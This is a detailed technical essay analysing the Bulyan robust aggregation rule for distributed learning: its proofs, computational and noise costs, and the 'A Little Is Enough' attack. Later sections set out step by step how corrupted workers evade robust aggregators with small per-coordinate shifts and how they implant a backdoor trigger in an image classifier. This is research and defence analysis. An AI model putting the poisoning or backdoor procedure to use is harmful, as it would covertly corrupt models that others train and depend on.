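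For 39 workers and f = 9, Bulyan's factor in front of σ is 16.4, slightly better than Krum's 18.3. For seven workers and f = 1, it is 7.3, compared with 4.2 for Krum. At the minimum number of workers, Bulyan's factor is smaller than Krum's from f = 7 upwards. The argument therefore does not confirm El Mhamdi and colleagues' claim that Bulyan's angle is never wider than the base rule's. If a server with 39 workers stops after n−2f−2 picks, it outputs the median of the selected values, and the factor falls to 5.5.

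This proof does not depend on the base rule. It holds even if the server selects the vectors at random or lets the attackers choose them, as long as it selects at least 2f+1 vectors and then drops 2f values per coordinate. Bulyan therefore converges under this noise condition even when the base rule is the medoid, which is not resilient on its own.

### What the Krum stage adds

Neither guarantee depends on Krum, and the coordinate-wise median of all n vectors satisfies both with smaller constants. This median lies within R of every honest value, half the distance Bulyan's bound allows. In the single-coordinate attack with 39 workers and f = 9, the nine false values push the median to the 20th of the 30 honest values, typically about 0.4s above the true value. Bulyan's error under the same attack is about s, because its selection stage raises the share of Byzantine vectors among the vectors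 it keeps.

Krum helps against vectors whose overall distance from the honest gradients is large. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* tested an attack in which six of 20 workers send the negative sum of all honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. On MNIST, the coordinate-wise median converged to a bad solution, while Krum trained more slowly but reached the same accuracy as training without an attack. The six extreme values shift the median by about half a standard deviation on every coordinate, always against the gradient. When the true gradient is small compared with the noise, this shift can reverse the update.

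With nine such vectors among 39, the median of all the values would shift by about 0.4s. Bulyan's selection stage keeps out at least eight of the nine, which reduces the shift to less than 0.1s. But a server does not need Krum to get this benefit. In the same test, training with mean around median went as if there were no attack, because the rule dropped exactly the false values.

The selection stage therefore helps Bulyan against crude attacks but doesn't improve its worst case, because attackers can get past Krum by staying close enough to the honest vectors.

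### How later papers treat the proofs

Bulyan's inventors repeated the original claims in later work. In 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that the 2018 analysis guarantees that Bulyan inherits resilience, and they based their proof for multi-Bulyan on that analysis. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) gives Bulyan the same theoretical requirements as Krum. In the summary of his doctoral thesis, *Robust Distributed Learning* (2020), El Mhamdi still describes Bulyan as proven to strengthen any aggregation rule in very high dimension. Rouault is more critical in the summary of *Practical Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022). He mentions problems in the construction of robust rules, or in an assumption they share, that left them very vulnerable in practice, but he does not name Bulyan.

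The repaired argument does not extend to multi-Bulyan, which computes the median from the selected vectors but then averages values taken from Multi-Krum's outputs. Each output is an average of several vectors, so a single Byzantine vector can contaminate many of them. With seven workers and f = 1, multi-Bulyan calls Multi-Krum three times, averaging four, three and two vectors. An attacker whose vector ranks second in every call is never removed and enters all three averages, so at least a quarter of the false entry reaches the model whichever average the server uses. The 2019 proof does not rule out this attack. Ranking second three times would take careful tuning, but an attacker who sees every honest gradient can calculate the scores in advance.

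### Weak and strong resilience

El-Mhamdi and colleagues introduced two formal definitions in 2019 to separate what Krum promises from what Bulyan is meant to add. *Weak* Byzantine resilience requires only that the parameters almost surely converge to a point where the gradient of the cost is zero. A rule has *strong* Byzantine resilience if, in addition, for every coordinate i there is an honest gradient V with

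$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|F[i]-V[i]\big| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\right) ,$$

where F is the rule's output. The definition asks for closeness to *some* honest gradient, while Proposition 2 promises it for *any*. The difference is small if the worker is fixed in advance, because two honest workers typically differ by only about s on a coordinate. More importantly, the definition omits σ, so it makes sense only if the total noise stays fixed as d grows. If each coordinate keeps the same noise s, the difference between two honest workers does not shrink as 1/√d either.

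The definition of strong resilience limits the error in each round but doesn't restrict where training ends, although El-Mhamdi and colleagues motivate it as a requirement that training should not end at a bad optimum. Whether the limit protects a good minimum depends on the cost function.

In the earlier example of a cost with two minima, the slope between the good minimum and the ridge reaches about 0.49. With s = 0.01, an attacker facing Bulyan can add only about 0.013 to the entry for w. The honest gradient easily outweighs that, so the model stays at the good minimum. If the noise on w were above about 0.4, the attacker could add more than 0.49 and push the model over the ridge, even though the coordinate bound would still hold in every round. The bound also doesn't describe how the permitted errors on many coordinates add up.

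### How small the noise must be

For weak resilience, the 2019 paper keeps Krum's condition that η(n, f)·s√d be less than ‖g‖. With 39 workers and f = 9, the true gradient must therefore be more than 18 times as long as the noise of a single honest worker. (The formula printed in the paper's lemma gives an η of only 15.7 instead of 18.3, because its denominator is n−f−2. The proof below it ends with n−2f−2, which agrees with Krum's original theorem.)

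Suppose the noise has the same length as the gradient when each worker uses 83 images, the batch size in the 2018 MNIST tests. Meeting the condition would then take about 334 times as much data, or 27,700 images per worker in every round, which is nearly half of the 60,000 training images. The factor of 16.4 from the repaired proof would reduce this to about 22,400.

In 2020, El-Mhamdi and colleagues checked the condition during 400 training runs under attack, using Krum, the coordinate-wise median and Bulyan. In 394 of the runs, Krum's condition never held. In the other six, neither that condition nor the median's milder one held for more than four of the 3,000 steps. The variance of the honest gradients was often at least ten times too large.

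The convergence theorems therefore guaranteed almost nothing about these runs, whichever rule the server used. The coordinate bound is more useful in practice because it limits the error relative to the honest values in every round, however short the true gradient is. But if the gradient is shorter than the permitted error, the bound does not guarantee that the update moves in a direction that lowers the loss.

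### When different workers are false on different coordinates

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* defines *dimensional* (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, which differs from strong resilience despite the similar-sounding name. It applies the two conditions of the ordinary definition to the stronger attacker mentioned earlier, who can falsify different workers' values on different coordinates. Strong resilience restricts the attacker to the same f workers on every coordinate but sets a stricter limit on the error.

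Faults of this kind can occur even when the workers are honest, if something damages their messages. The paper simulated this on MNIST by dividing the model's parameters among 20 servers and letting an attacker tamper with the data arriving at one of them. The attacker multiplied each received number by −10²⁰ with a probability of 0.05%. Only the coordinate-wise median and mean around median withstood the attack.

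The network had about 118,000 parameters, and the affected server held about 5,900 of them. Each worker's vector therefore contained about three false entries on average, and around 95% of the vectors contained at least one. Krum needs a majority of the vectors to be clean, but typically only one was in each round. On any single coordinate, though, all 20 values were usually correct.

The tests did not include Bulyan, but the repaired argument covers this attacker too. It requires only that at most f of the selected values on any coordinate are false, which holds whichever vectors Krum picks. If the attacker chooses which values to falsify after seeing them all, n replaces n−f in the noise condition. The trimming stage alone therefore gives Bulyan dimensional resilience, which its base rule lacks.

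### The 2018 test under attack

El Mhamdi and colleagues found that Bulyan matched an average of the honest gradients under the single-coordinate attack in the test described earlier, which had 30 honest and nine Byzantine workers. They trained for 500 epochs on MNIST with mini-batches of 83 images, and for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with mini-batches of 128.

Shrinking steps do not explain why Bulyan withstood the attack on MNIST, because El Mhamdi and colleagues reduced the learning rate by only 5% over 500 epochs. On CIFAR-10, they reduced it by a third. The longer MNIST experiment used the same schedule as the first, and its learning rate fell by only 9% in 1,000 epochs. Krum's model never recovered from the first 50 epochs of that experiment, and smaller steps after the attack cannot explain why.

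The results fit the coordinate bound, which predicts an error of about s on the attacked parameter instead of hundreds or thousands of times s. They test the bound only indirectly, because El Mhamdi and colleagues measured the model's accuracy rather than the error on each coordinate. They also provide little support for Corollary 1, since the noise condition probably did not hold.

Bulyan's close match with averaging is also partly due to the attack. At the minimum number of workers, Bulyan averages only three values per coordinate, so its update should be noisier than the mean of 30 honest gradients. But if Krum selects all nine Byzantine vectors, trimming returns the honest mean on almost every coordinate, because that is what the attackers sent there. Bulyan's update is then nearly the same as the averaging update it is compared with. An attack that sent less accurate values on those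 coordinates would have been a harder test.

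## What Bulyan costs in computation, noise and speed

In every round, whether or not anyone attacks, Bulyan needs more workers, arithmetic and memory than averaging, and its updates are noisier.

### Counting the operations

Suppose that one call to the base rule costs C. The selection stage makes n−2f calls, at a cost of (n−2f)·C. On each of the d coordinates, the trimming stage has to find a median and the β values closest to it. Quickselect, an algorithm that finds the k-th smallest number in a list without fully sorting it, does both in an average time proportional to n. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore give the total as

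$$O\big((n-2f)\,C + dn\big) .$$

If the base rule is Krum, almost all of C goes into computing distances. With 39 workers there are 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs of vectors, and each squared distance takes about 3d operations (a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition per coordinate). Removing a vector does not change the distances between the others, so the server can compute the 741 distances once and reuse them. With f = 9, recomputing them in each of the 21 calls would mean computing 8,911 distances. If the server reuses them, later calls only update the scores, which takes almost no time when d is in the millions. Bulyan with Krum then takes O(n²d) operations, the same order as a single call to Krum.

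Averaging takes O(nd) operations. For a million parameters and 39 workers, that is about 39 million additions, while computing the distances takes about 2.2 billion operations, or 57 times as many. This ratio is about 1.5n however large d is, so Damaskinos and colleagues are wrong to say that the two require essentially the same computation when d is much larger than n. Both operation counts are linear in d, which is what El-Mhamdi and colleagues mean when they give the complexity as O(d), "like averaging", treating the number of workers as fixed.

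Federated learning can involve many workers. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, call Bulyan "not scalable" because it runs Krum many times and Krum compares every pair of models. Reusing the distances avoids recomputing them in each run, but Bulyan still has to compare every pair once. With 1,000 workers there are 499,500 pairs, and computing their distances takes about 1,500 times as many operations as averaging the models.

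### Memory and privacy

A server that computes an average can add each gradient to a running total and then delete it. Bulyan's server has to keep every gradient, because Krum cannot finish scoring until all of them have arrived, and trimming needs their individual entries. For a model with 10⁹ parameters, 39 gradients of four-byte numbers take up 156 GB, while a running total and one incoming gradient take up 8 GB.

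Several trusted servers can share the load, each holding some of the coordinates. A squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so each server can compute its part of the 741 sums and send those few numbers to the others. Each server can then trim its own coordinates without further exchange. This spreads the 156 GB over more machines but does not reduce the total.

Bulyan also conflicts with secure aggregation, a common privacy measure in federated learning. A client's update can reveal its training data, and *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) describes attacks that reconstruct such data from gradients. In secure aggregation, clients hide their updates by adding large random masks that cancel when the server adds the updates up, so the server learns only their sum. Both stages of Bulyan need the individual updates, and it can't use the masked ones instead because the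 distances between them reveal nothing about the real updates.

A compromise would be to divide the clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group and run Bulyan on the group sums. But a single Byzantine client can corrupt its group's sum, so Bulyan would need 4f+3 groups. With f = 9 and ten clients per group, that means 390 clients instead of 39.

Gilbert argues that secure aggregation fails if the server itself is malicious, since it can invent fake clients to obtain the masks. He proposes that clients protect themselves by adding noise to their updates, and that they add more when more clients take part, because averaging over many clients removes most of it. This works less well with Bulyan, which removes less of the noise than a full average does. The noise also spreads out the honest updates, which gives attackers more room to deviate.

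### Noise when nobody attacks

With 39 workers and f = 9, the 2018 version of Bulyan averages only three values per coordinate. Averaging three randomly chosen gradients would give noise of 0.58s. Bulyan's noise is considerably lower because its three values come from the middle of 21, and the middle of a large sample is fairly stable.

We can estimate the noise in each rule's update if the honest noise is normally distributed and nobody attacks. Krum's choice is then nearly random with respect to any one coordinate.

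| Rule (39 workers, f = 9) | Noise on one coordinate | Equivalent to averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.16s | 39 gradients |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.20s | 25 gradients |
| Bulyan, 21 selected | 0.27s | 13 gradients |
| Bulyan, 19 selected | 0.28s | 12 gradients |
| Krum | about s | 1 gradient |

The variance of Bulyan's update is thus about three times that of the mean, and each worker would need batches about three times as large to compensate. The increase is much smaller when f is small. With f = 1, Bulyan averages 35 of the 39 values and is almost as accurate as the mean.

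El Mhamdi and colleagues measured Bulyan's effect on training with 39 honest workers and f set to 9. They compared its accuracy with that of averaging after a fixed number of epochs (their term for rounds of training, not passes through the data), using batches of up to 48 images on MNIST and 96 on CIFAR-10. They compared them at epoch 250 on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, the plot's caption gives epoch 250, but its axis gives 350. Bulyan's loss of speed was smallest with batches of at least 24 images on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

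Larger batches reduce the noise of both Bulyan and averaging until it matters little, but the ratio between the two stays the same. With 24 images per batch, averaging uses 936 images per update, and by the estimate above Bulyan's update is as accurate as an average over about 320. That is probably enough for a task as easy as MNIST. Accuracy at a fixed epoch also may not show a difference in speed if both models have stopped improving by then.

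Small batches can also bias Bulyan's output, which the table doesn't show because it assumes normal noise. Suppose the gradient on some coordinate is 1 for a tenth of the images and 0 for the rest, so the true average is 0.1. If each worker uses one image, most of the values are 0. The median and the three values closest to it are then almost always 0, so Bulyan hardly ever updates this parameter. With 24 images per worker, the values cluster around 0.1 and Bulyan's output averages about 0.09. El Mhamdi and colleagues write that Bulyan adds no bias to the gradient estimate, but their argument covers only the angle between the estimate and the true gradient.

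Experiments with the coordinate-wise median fit this explanation. Damaskinos and colleagues found that with batches of 250 images, the median needed no more updates than averaging, but with batches of 20 it never reached the same accuracy. Bulyan, with Multi-Krum as its base rule, did reach that accuracy with batches of 20.

### Multi-Bulyan: averaging before trimming

El-Mhamdi and colleagues designed multi-Bulyan to recover some of the accuracy that Bulyan loses by discarding honest gradients. The server proceeds as follows:

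1. Call Multi-Krum on the k vectors that remain. Put the lowest-scoring one in the selection set, and store the average of the k−f−2 lowest-scoring ones separately.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring vector and repeat, for n−2f−2 calls in all.
3. On each coordinate, compute the median of the selection set.
4. Output the mean of the β stored averages closest to that median, where β = n−4f−2.

With 39 workers and f = 9, there are 19 calls. The first averages 28 vectors and the last averages 10. Since β is 1, each entry of the update comes from only one of the 19 averages. Their noise ranges from about 0.19s to 0.32s, so the update's noise may not be lower than Bulyan's 0.27s. Averaging does reduce the bias from small batches, because an average of many skewed values is less skewed than the values themselves.

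El-Mhamdi and colleagues claim that, when no worker is Byzantine, multi-Bulyan trains at (n−2f−2)/n times the speed of averaging. In the example this is 19/39, or 49%, so training would take about twice as many steps. With f = 1 it would be 90%. They derive this ratio by treating the output as an average of n−2f−2 gradients. The algorithm does not compute such an average, although each stored vector is made from 10 to 28 vectors, and 19 is within that range. So 49% is a plausible estimate, but their proof does not establish it.

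Damaskinos and colleagues give the square root of the same ratio, which is 70% in the example. When noise limits training, the 49% figure applies to the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy, which is proportional to the variance of the update. The 70% figure applies to the error left after a given number of steps, which is proportional to the square root of the variance. Early in training, when the true gradient is large compared with the noise, the loss of speed can be much smaller than either figure.

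El-Mhamdi and colleagues also tested multi-Bulyan on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, with 11 honest workers and f = 2. They trained a network with 431,080 parameters for 3,000 steps, using batches of 5 to 50 images, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Multi-Bulyan and Multi-Krum came close to the accuracy of averaging, while the coordinate-wise median was noticeably less accurate. They measured the highest accuracy reached during training, so the test does not check the claimed speed, which for these settings is 5/11 the speed of averaging.

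They say the median does poorly because it keeps the equivalent of only one gradient. But for normal noise, the median of 11 values is about as accurate as an average of seven. The bias from skewed gradients may explain the result better, especially for the smallest batches.

### Timings on a 2017 graphics card

El-Mhamdi and colleagues timed the rules on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. They filled the gradients with random numbers and compared multi-Bulyan with the median function in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. Multi-Bulyan was faster when there were few workers:

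| Parameters | Multi-Bulyan beat PyTorch's median up to |
|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 9 workers |
| 10⁶ | 13 workers |
| 10⁷ | 15 workers |

The other rules ran with up to 39 workers, but multi-Bulyan ran only with fewer than 24, so these timings do not cover it in the example of 39 workers. The limit came from the small, fast memory on the graphics chip, not the card's main memory, and a different program could avoid it.

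A rule that takes O(n²d) time can run faster than one that should take O(nd) because of how graphics processors work. They run threads in groups of, for example, 32, and all the threads in a group execute the same instruction at once. Computing distances suits this design because it repeats the same additions and multiplications many times. The usual median-finding algorithms branch after each comparison, so different threads need different instructions and have to wait for each other.

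A better median program removes most of this advantage. Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020), in *Garfield*, wrote one that sorts values with almost no branching, and tested it on the same type of card with 10⁷ parameters. Its running time stayed very close to that of averaging, which took about 8 milliseconds for fewer than 15 vectors. Bulyan's running time grew with the square of the number of workers. Multi-Bulyan's lead in 2019 was therefore due more to PyTorch's slow median at the time than to differences between the rules.

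### Overheads in complete systems

Aggregation is only part of a training round, so a slow rule does not slow training by the same factor. Damaskinos and colleagues measured the total effect in AggregaThor, their system for running robust rules on TensorFlow. They trained a network with 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using 19 honest workers with f = 4 and a server, all on ordinary processors. TensorFlow with plain averaging reached half of its final accuracy in 3 minutes and 9 seconds. Multi-Krum took 19% longer, and Bulyan took 43% longer, about four and a half minutes in total. AggregaThor with averaging also took 7% longer than TensorFlow, so the robust rule does not account for all of the delay.

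Aggregation took 52% of the running time with Bulyan, against 27% with Multi-Krum and 35% with the median. At 52%, aggregation would roughly double the length of a round. Bulyan therefore slows each round by more than the 43% delay suggests, unless TensorFlow's own rounds were longer to begin with.

The share depends on how long the workers take to compute their gradients. On the small network, Bulyan fell further behind TensorFlow as the number of workers grew beyond six. It scaled better on ResNet50, a much larger image classifier, because computing the gradients took far longer than combining them.

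Setting f higher makes each round of Bulyan faster, because Bulyan calls Krum fewer times and Krum counts fewer neighbours. With 19 workers, training with Bulyan was slightly faster at f = 4 than at f = 1, because the quicker rounds made up for the noisier updates.

Damaskinos and colleagues also ran Draco, a system in which several workers compute the same gradients so that the server can correct false ones. It needs only 2f+1 workers, but each update requires 2f+1 times as many gradient computations. Draco processed at most a tenth as many batches per second as the TensorFlow-based systems, including the one with Bulyan.

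Guerraoui and colleagues used Bulyan in a more demanding setting, where one of the six servers could be Byzantine as well as three of the 18 workers. Each server went ahead once it had 15 gradients, which is the 4f+3 that Bulyan needs when f = 3. Without any attack, training was 1.9 to 6.4 times slower than in ordinary TensorFlow, for models with about 80,000 to 129 million parameters.

Most of this slowdown had causes other than Bulyan. A version that used plain averaging and replicated the server only to survive crashes was nearly as slow, with a slowdown of 1.8 to 6.4 times. Guerraoui and colleagues found that communication accounted for more than 75% of the overhead for ResNet-50, and robust aggregation for less than 11%. *Garfield* and AggregaThor thus give very different impressions of how much aggregation slows training, largely because *Garfield* adds traffic between servers and trains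 a larger model. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019) reports an overhead of only about 32% for another system with several servers, but that system uses Brute instead of Bulyan.

The processors in these clusters date from the mid-2010s, so the absolute times are out of date, but we can still use the operation counts to estimate times for a larger model. With 10⁹ parameters and 39 workers, computing the distances takes about 2.2 trillion operations. Hardware that sustains ten trillion operations per second would finish in about 0.2 seconds, if it can hold the data. Receiving the 156 GB of gradients over a 10-gigabit connection, like the one in the AggregaThor tests, would take about two minutes.

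A central server that averages would have to wait just as long for the same gradients, but averaging does not require a central server. Machines can add up partial sums and pass them on, so that none of them has to receive all 39 gradients. Bulyan cannot do this, because it has to compare separate values that a partial sum no longer contains. For very large models, the extra communication may take more time than computing the distances.

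## Small shifts in every coordinate: the attack that stays inside Bulyan's limits

Bulyan keeps each entry of the update within a few standard deviations of the honest values, but this does not keep the whole update close to the true gradient. If each of the d entries is off by one standard deviation, s, the error vector has length s√d. This equals σ, the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one.

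### How small errors add up

Honest noise is just as long but does little harm, because it points in a new direction each round. Over T rounds, one honest worker's noise adds up to a length of about σ√T. An attacker can push each parameter the same way in every round, so the error grows in proportion to T. After 100 rounds, a constant push of s adds up to 100s on each parameter, while random noise of the same size adds up to about 10s. Even a push of 0.1s matches the noise after 100 rounds and exceeds it after that. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) classes such attacks as "time-coupled", because the bias is hard to detect in any one round but accumulates.

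We can work out where a constant push takes the model. If the server always receives g + Δ, where g is the true gradient and Δ is fixed, it is following the gradient of a tilted cost function,

$$Q(x) + \langle \Delta, x\rangle .$$

Training then settles where the true gradient cancels the push, at a point where the original cost still has a slope of ‖Δ‖. If Q is a simple bowl, $Q(x)=\tfrac h2\|x-x^*\|^2$ with its minimum at x*, the model ends up with an excess cost of

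$$\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2h} = \frac{1}{2h}\sum_{i=1}^d \Delta_i^2 .$$

With h = 1 and s = 0.01, an error of s on one parameter raises the loss by 0.00005. The same error on each of a million parameters raises it by 50, as much as an error of 1,000s on one parameter. Bulyan's trimming stage removes the single large error but can let the million small ones through. In a real network the noise changes during training and the loss is not quadratic, so this example shows only how the damage scales with d.

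As long as the true gradient g and the attacker's shift Δ satisfy ‖g‖ > ‖Δ‖, the update has a positive component along g whatever the direction of Δ, so a small enough step still lowers the cost. An attacker who can shift every entry by about s can therefore stall training only where ‖g‖ is at most about σ.

### The attack, step by step

In 2019, Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg built an attack on this principle and described it in *A Little Is Enough*. It does not require the attacker to see any honest worker's data or messages. With m corrupted workers, each round goes as follows:

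1. Each corrupted worker computes a gradient on its own data, as an honest worker would.
2. On each coordinate j, the attacker calculates the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $s_j$ of those m gradients.
3. The attacker chooses a number of deviations, z, from n and m alone.
4. All m workers send the same vector, whose j-th entry is $\mu_j + z\,s_j$.

In the original version, workers send updated parameters instead of gradients. If each worker takes a single training step, the two versions differ only in sign, because raising a parameter corresponds to lowering its gradient entry.

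Twelve corrupted workers are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate fairly well. For normally distributed noise, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.29s and the estimated standard deviation by about 20%. These errors vary across coordinates and rounds, so they do not build up the way the shift does.

The experiments may not have tested this version of the attack. A conference reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* pointed out that the evaluation did not state whether the 12 malicious workers could see the others' data. If they could, the results do not directly support the claim that the attack works without that knowledge, although the small estimation errors suggest it would.

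### How large the shift can be

The attacker wants the median to land on the false value, so that trimming keeps the copies around it. For this, the m copies and the honest values that happen to lie beyond them must together form a majority. The number of honest values needed is

$$q = \left\lfloor \tfrac n2 + 1 \right\rfloor - m .$$

Baruch and colleagues then choose the largest z for which

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-q}{n},$$

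where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. In their example, 24 of 50 workers are corrupted. Two honest values must lie beyond the false one, so Φ(z) has to be below 0.96, which gives z = 1.75.

The experiments used n = 51 and m = 12, the most that Bulyan permits. A majority of 51 is 26, so 14 honest values must lie beyond the shift. Φ(z) must therefore be below 37/51, which limits z to about 0.60. But Bulyan takes its median over only the 27 vectors in the selection set. If Krum has selected all 12 corrupted vectors, a majority of 14 requires only two honest values, and the limit on z rises to about 1.45 because the selection stage has discarded honest vectors.

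Both figures are somewhat too high. The formula divides by all n workers, but only the honest ones can supply the values beyond the shift. Another reviewer wrote the condition with n−m in place of n, as Φ(z) ≤ (n−m−q)/(n−m), which gives smaller shifts:

| | All 51 workers | Selection set of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed for a majority | 26 | 14 |
| Honest values needed beyond the shift | 14 | 2 |
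| z by the original formula | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| z counting honest workers only | 0.36 | 1.11 |

The widening is even greater with the corrected formula, about threefold.

By the counts in *A Little Is Enough*, corrupted vectors can make up at most 12 of the 27 in the selection set, or 44%. The paper gives the maximum as 48%, which is double the 24% corrupted share among all workers. That figure would be correct for the later version of Bulyan, which selects only 25 vectors.

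Krum also has to select the copies. A shift of z deviations on every coordinate has a total length of zσ, and the earlier score comparison gives a limit of 1.36σ for Krum's first call when n = 51 and f = 12. Baruch and colleagues used shifts of up to 1.5 deviations, slightly beyond that limit, and report that Krum still selected the malicious vector. A possible reason is that real workers are not equally noisy. A copy's score includes distances to only 26 of the 39 honest vectors, so the 13 farthest are left out, while the score of an honest vector with no corrupted neighbours includes distances to 37 of the other 38. Unequal noise therefore raises honest scores more than it raises the copies' scores.

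### What the attack did to accuracy

Baruch and colleagues reused the two network designs from the 2018 Bulyan paper. They first measured how much harm a constant shift does if no rule resists it, by having all 51 workers shift every parameter in every round. These were the highest accuracies that the models reached:

| Shift on every parameter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
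| 0.5 deviations | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 deviation | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 deviations | 77.8% | 17.5% |

Shifting each coordinate by half a standard deviation was enough to halve the accuracy on CIFAR-10. MNIST is an easier task, and the workers' gradients soon point in similar directions, so a shift of one standard deviation is smaller relative to the gradient.

They attacked each rule on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the workers corrupted and a shift of one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with trimming alone and 28% with plain averaging. These must be relative falls, because the accuracy without an attack was only 59.6%.

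We can compare these losses with how far the attack should move the update. The estimates below assume normal noise, ten corrupted workers out of 51, and a selection set that contains all ten copies. At a distance of one σ, Bulyan should select nearly all of the copies.

| Rule | Estimated shift of each entry | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.2s | 28% | 43% |
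| Trimming alone | 0.5s | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.7s | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0s | 66% | 20% |

Ranking the rules by estimated shift gives the same order as ranking them by loss. Krum passes the whole false vector into the model, and its 20% accuracy is almost the same as when every worker shifted by one standard deviation.

The experiment also compares Bulyan with its trimming stage alone, which the 2018 tests did not do. This stage, called "trimmed mean" in the experiment, was applied to all 51 vectors without Krum. It lost less accuracy than Bulyan, so selecting vectors with Krum first increased the damage from this attack.

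The four rules ranked in the same order on MNIST, with 12 corrupted workers and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Even with fewer workers corrupted, 5% of the total, the attack lowered Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 33%.

One reviewer called the experiments oversimplified because they covered only small datasets and one fixed set-up. The networks are tiny by current standards, so the exact losses are a poor guide to those of a large modern model. The ranking of the aggregation rules follows from the arithmetic and should depend less on the network.

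### A hidden trigger

An attacker can use the same permitted range to install a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. In each round, the attacker starts from the estimated mean parameters and trains the model on images with the trigger, using the loss

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{j=1}^d \left(\frac{\text{new}_j-\text{old}_j}{z\,s_j}\right)^2 .$$

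The first term rewards the chosen answer, and the second penalises moving each parameter away from its mean, relative to the permitted shift. The attacker then brings any parameter still more than z standard deviations from its mean back to that limit, and all the corrupted workers send the result.

Baruch and colleagues used a bright square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner as the trigger and tried to make the model label every image with that square as class 0. They set both z and α to 0.2 and again corrupted 12 of 51 workers.

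| Rule | Trigger works, MNIST | Trigger works, CIFAR-10 | Points of accuracy lost on normal images, MNIST | Points of accuracy lost on normal images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Trimming alone | 100% | 80.7% | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 0.8 | 7.7 |

On MNIST, the model trained with Bulyan lost less than one percentage point of ordinary accuracy, and the trigger worked almost every time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by nearly eight points, which an operator might notice, but only if they knew what accuracy to expect.

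A shift of 0.2 standard deviations is enough here, probably because the honest workers' gradients barely counteract it. Their data contain no images with the bright square, so training on them does little to remove the model's response to the trigger. The attack on overall accuracy, by contrast, has to outweigh honest gradients that keep correcting the model's errors.

In the 2020 version of their paper on multi-Bulyan, El-Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that it tolerates poisoning attacks unless a majority of users take part. Baruch and colleagues did not test multi-Bulyan, but in their experiments less than a quarter of the workers poisoned a model that used ordinary Bulyan.

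### Why averaging did best

Plain averaging had the smallest losses in all these tests because it dilutes the false values. With 12 of 51 workers shifting by 1.5 deviations, the average moves by 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36 deviations. The robust rules favour values near the centre of those received, and the attackers place their copies where these rules will locate that centre.

This is no reason to go back to averaging, since a single corrupted worker can set the average to anything. An attacker who does not know which rule the server uses can also prepare for both. One corrupted worker sends a huge vector to ruin an average, and the other 11 carry out the small-shift attack. If the server uses Bulyan, the huge vector has no effect, but the other 11 vectors still shift the result.

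Averaging did not perform best in every test of small shifts. When Baruch and colleagues raised z to 1 and α to 0.5 on MNIST, the trigger worked on 100% of images under averaging, while the model still classified 95.6% of normal images correctly. The robust rules lost more accuracy on normal images in that test.

Draco has several workers compute the same gradients, which requires extra computation. Honest workers send identical answers to the same task, so there is no variation among their answers in which an attacker could hide a small shift. A reviewer noted that Draco's guarantee assumes nothing about how the attackers behave.

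### The reply from Bulyan's inventors

El-Mhamdi and colleagues responded to the attack in the 2020 version of their multi-Bulyan paper. They argued that it does not contradict their proofs, which guarantee progress only while the true gradient is large compared with the noise. Near convergence the gradient shrinks and this condition fails, so they were not surprised that false vectors get through. They wrote that early stopping already deals with this in practice. An operator tests the model on separate data during training and keeps the best version, so damage done after convergence does not matter. They accepted that the attack would be effective if it prevented progress in the early steps.

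The first part of the reply is correct. With n = 51 and f = 12, Krum's condition requires the gradient to be more than 23 times as long as σ. A shift of 1.5σ would turn such a gradient by less than 4 degrees. A reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* made the same objection more bluntly, asking whether it was a tautology to show that defences fail "outside their working hypothesis". The paper's published abstract does not dispute this. It attributes the attack's success to high variance among workers, which it reports is high enough even on MNIST.

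The part about early stopping does not fit the results. In Baruch and colleagues' procedure, the server tests the model after every round and returns the most accurate version, which has the same effect as early stopping. If the attack had done its damage only after convergence, the best version under Bulyan would have been close to 59.6% accurate. It was about 29% accurate, so the attack must have interfered long before the model became accurate.

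Early stopping doesn't help against a backdoor either. In a related test, the attacker made the model misclassify one chosen image. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, including in the rounds with the highest overall accuracy, so an operator who kept the model from the most accurate round would have kept the backdoor too.

Measurements by Bulyan's inventors, El-Mhamdi and colleagues, also from 2020, count against the idea that the condition fails only near convergence. In 394 of the 400 attacked runs described earlier, the condition did not hold at any step. They found that the variance was often one to two orders of magnitude too high. Because their settings were close to those of Baruch and colleagues, they concluded that the condition had probably failed in the 2019 experiments too.

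Of the rules tested, the coordinate-wise median has the mildest condition on the variance σ². With 51 workers and f = 12, it requires σ² to be below 1/39 of ‖g‖². The gradient g is about 2σ long if the variance is ten times this limit, and about 0.6σ long if it is 100 times the limit. A shift of 1.5σ is then comparable to the gradient or longer, and a constant push of that size can stall training.

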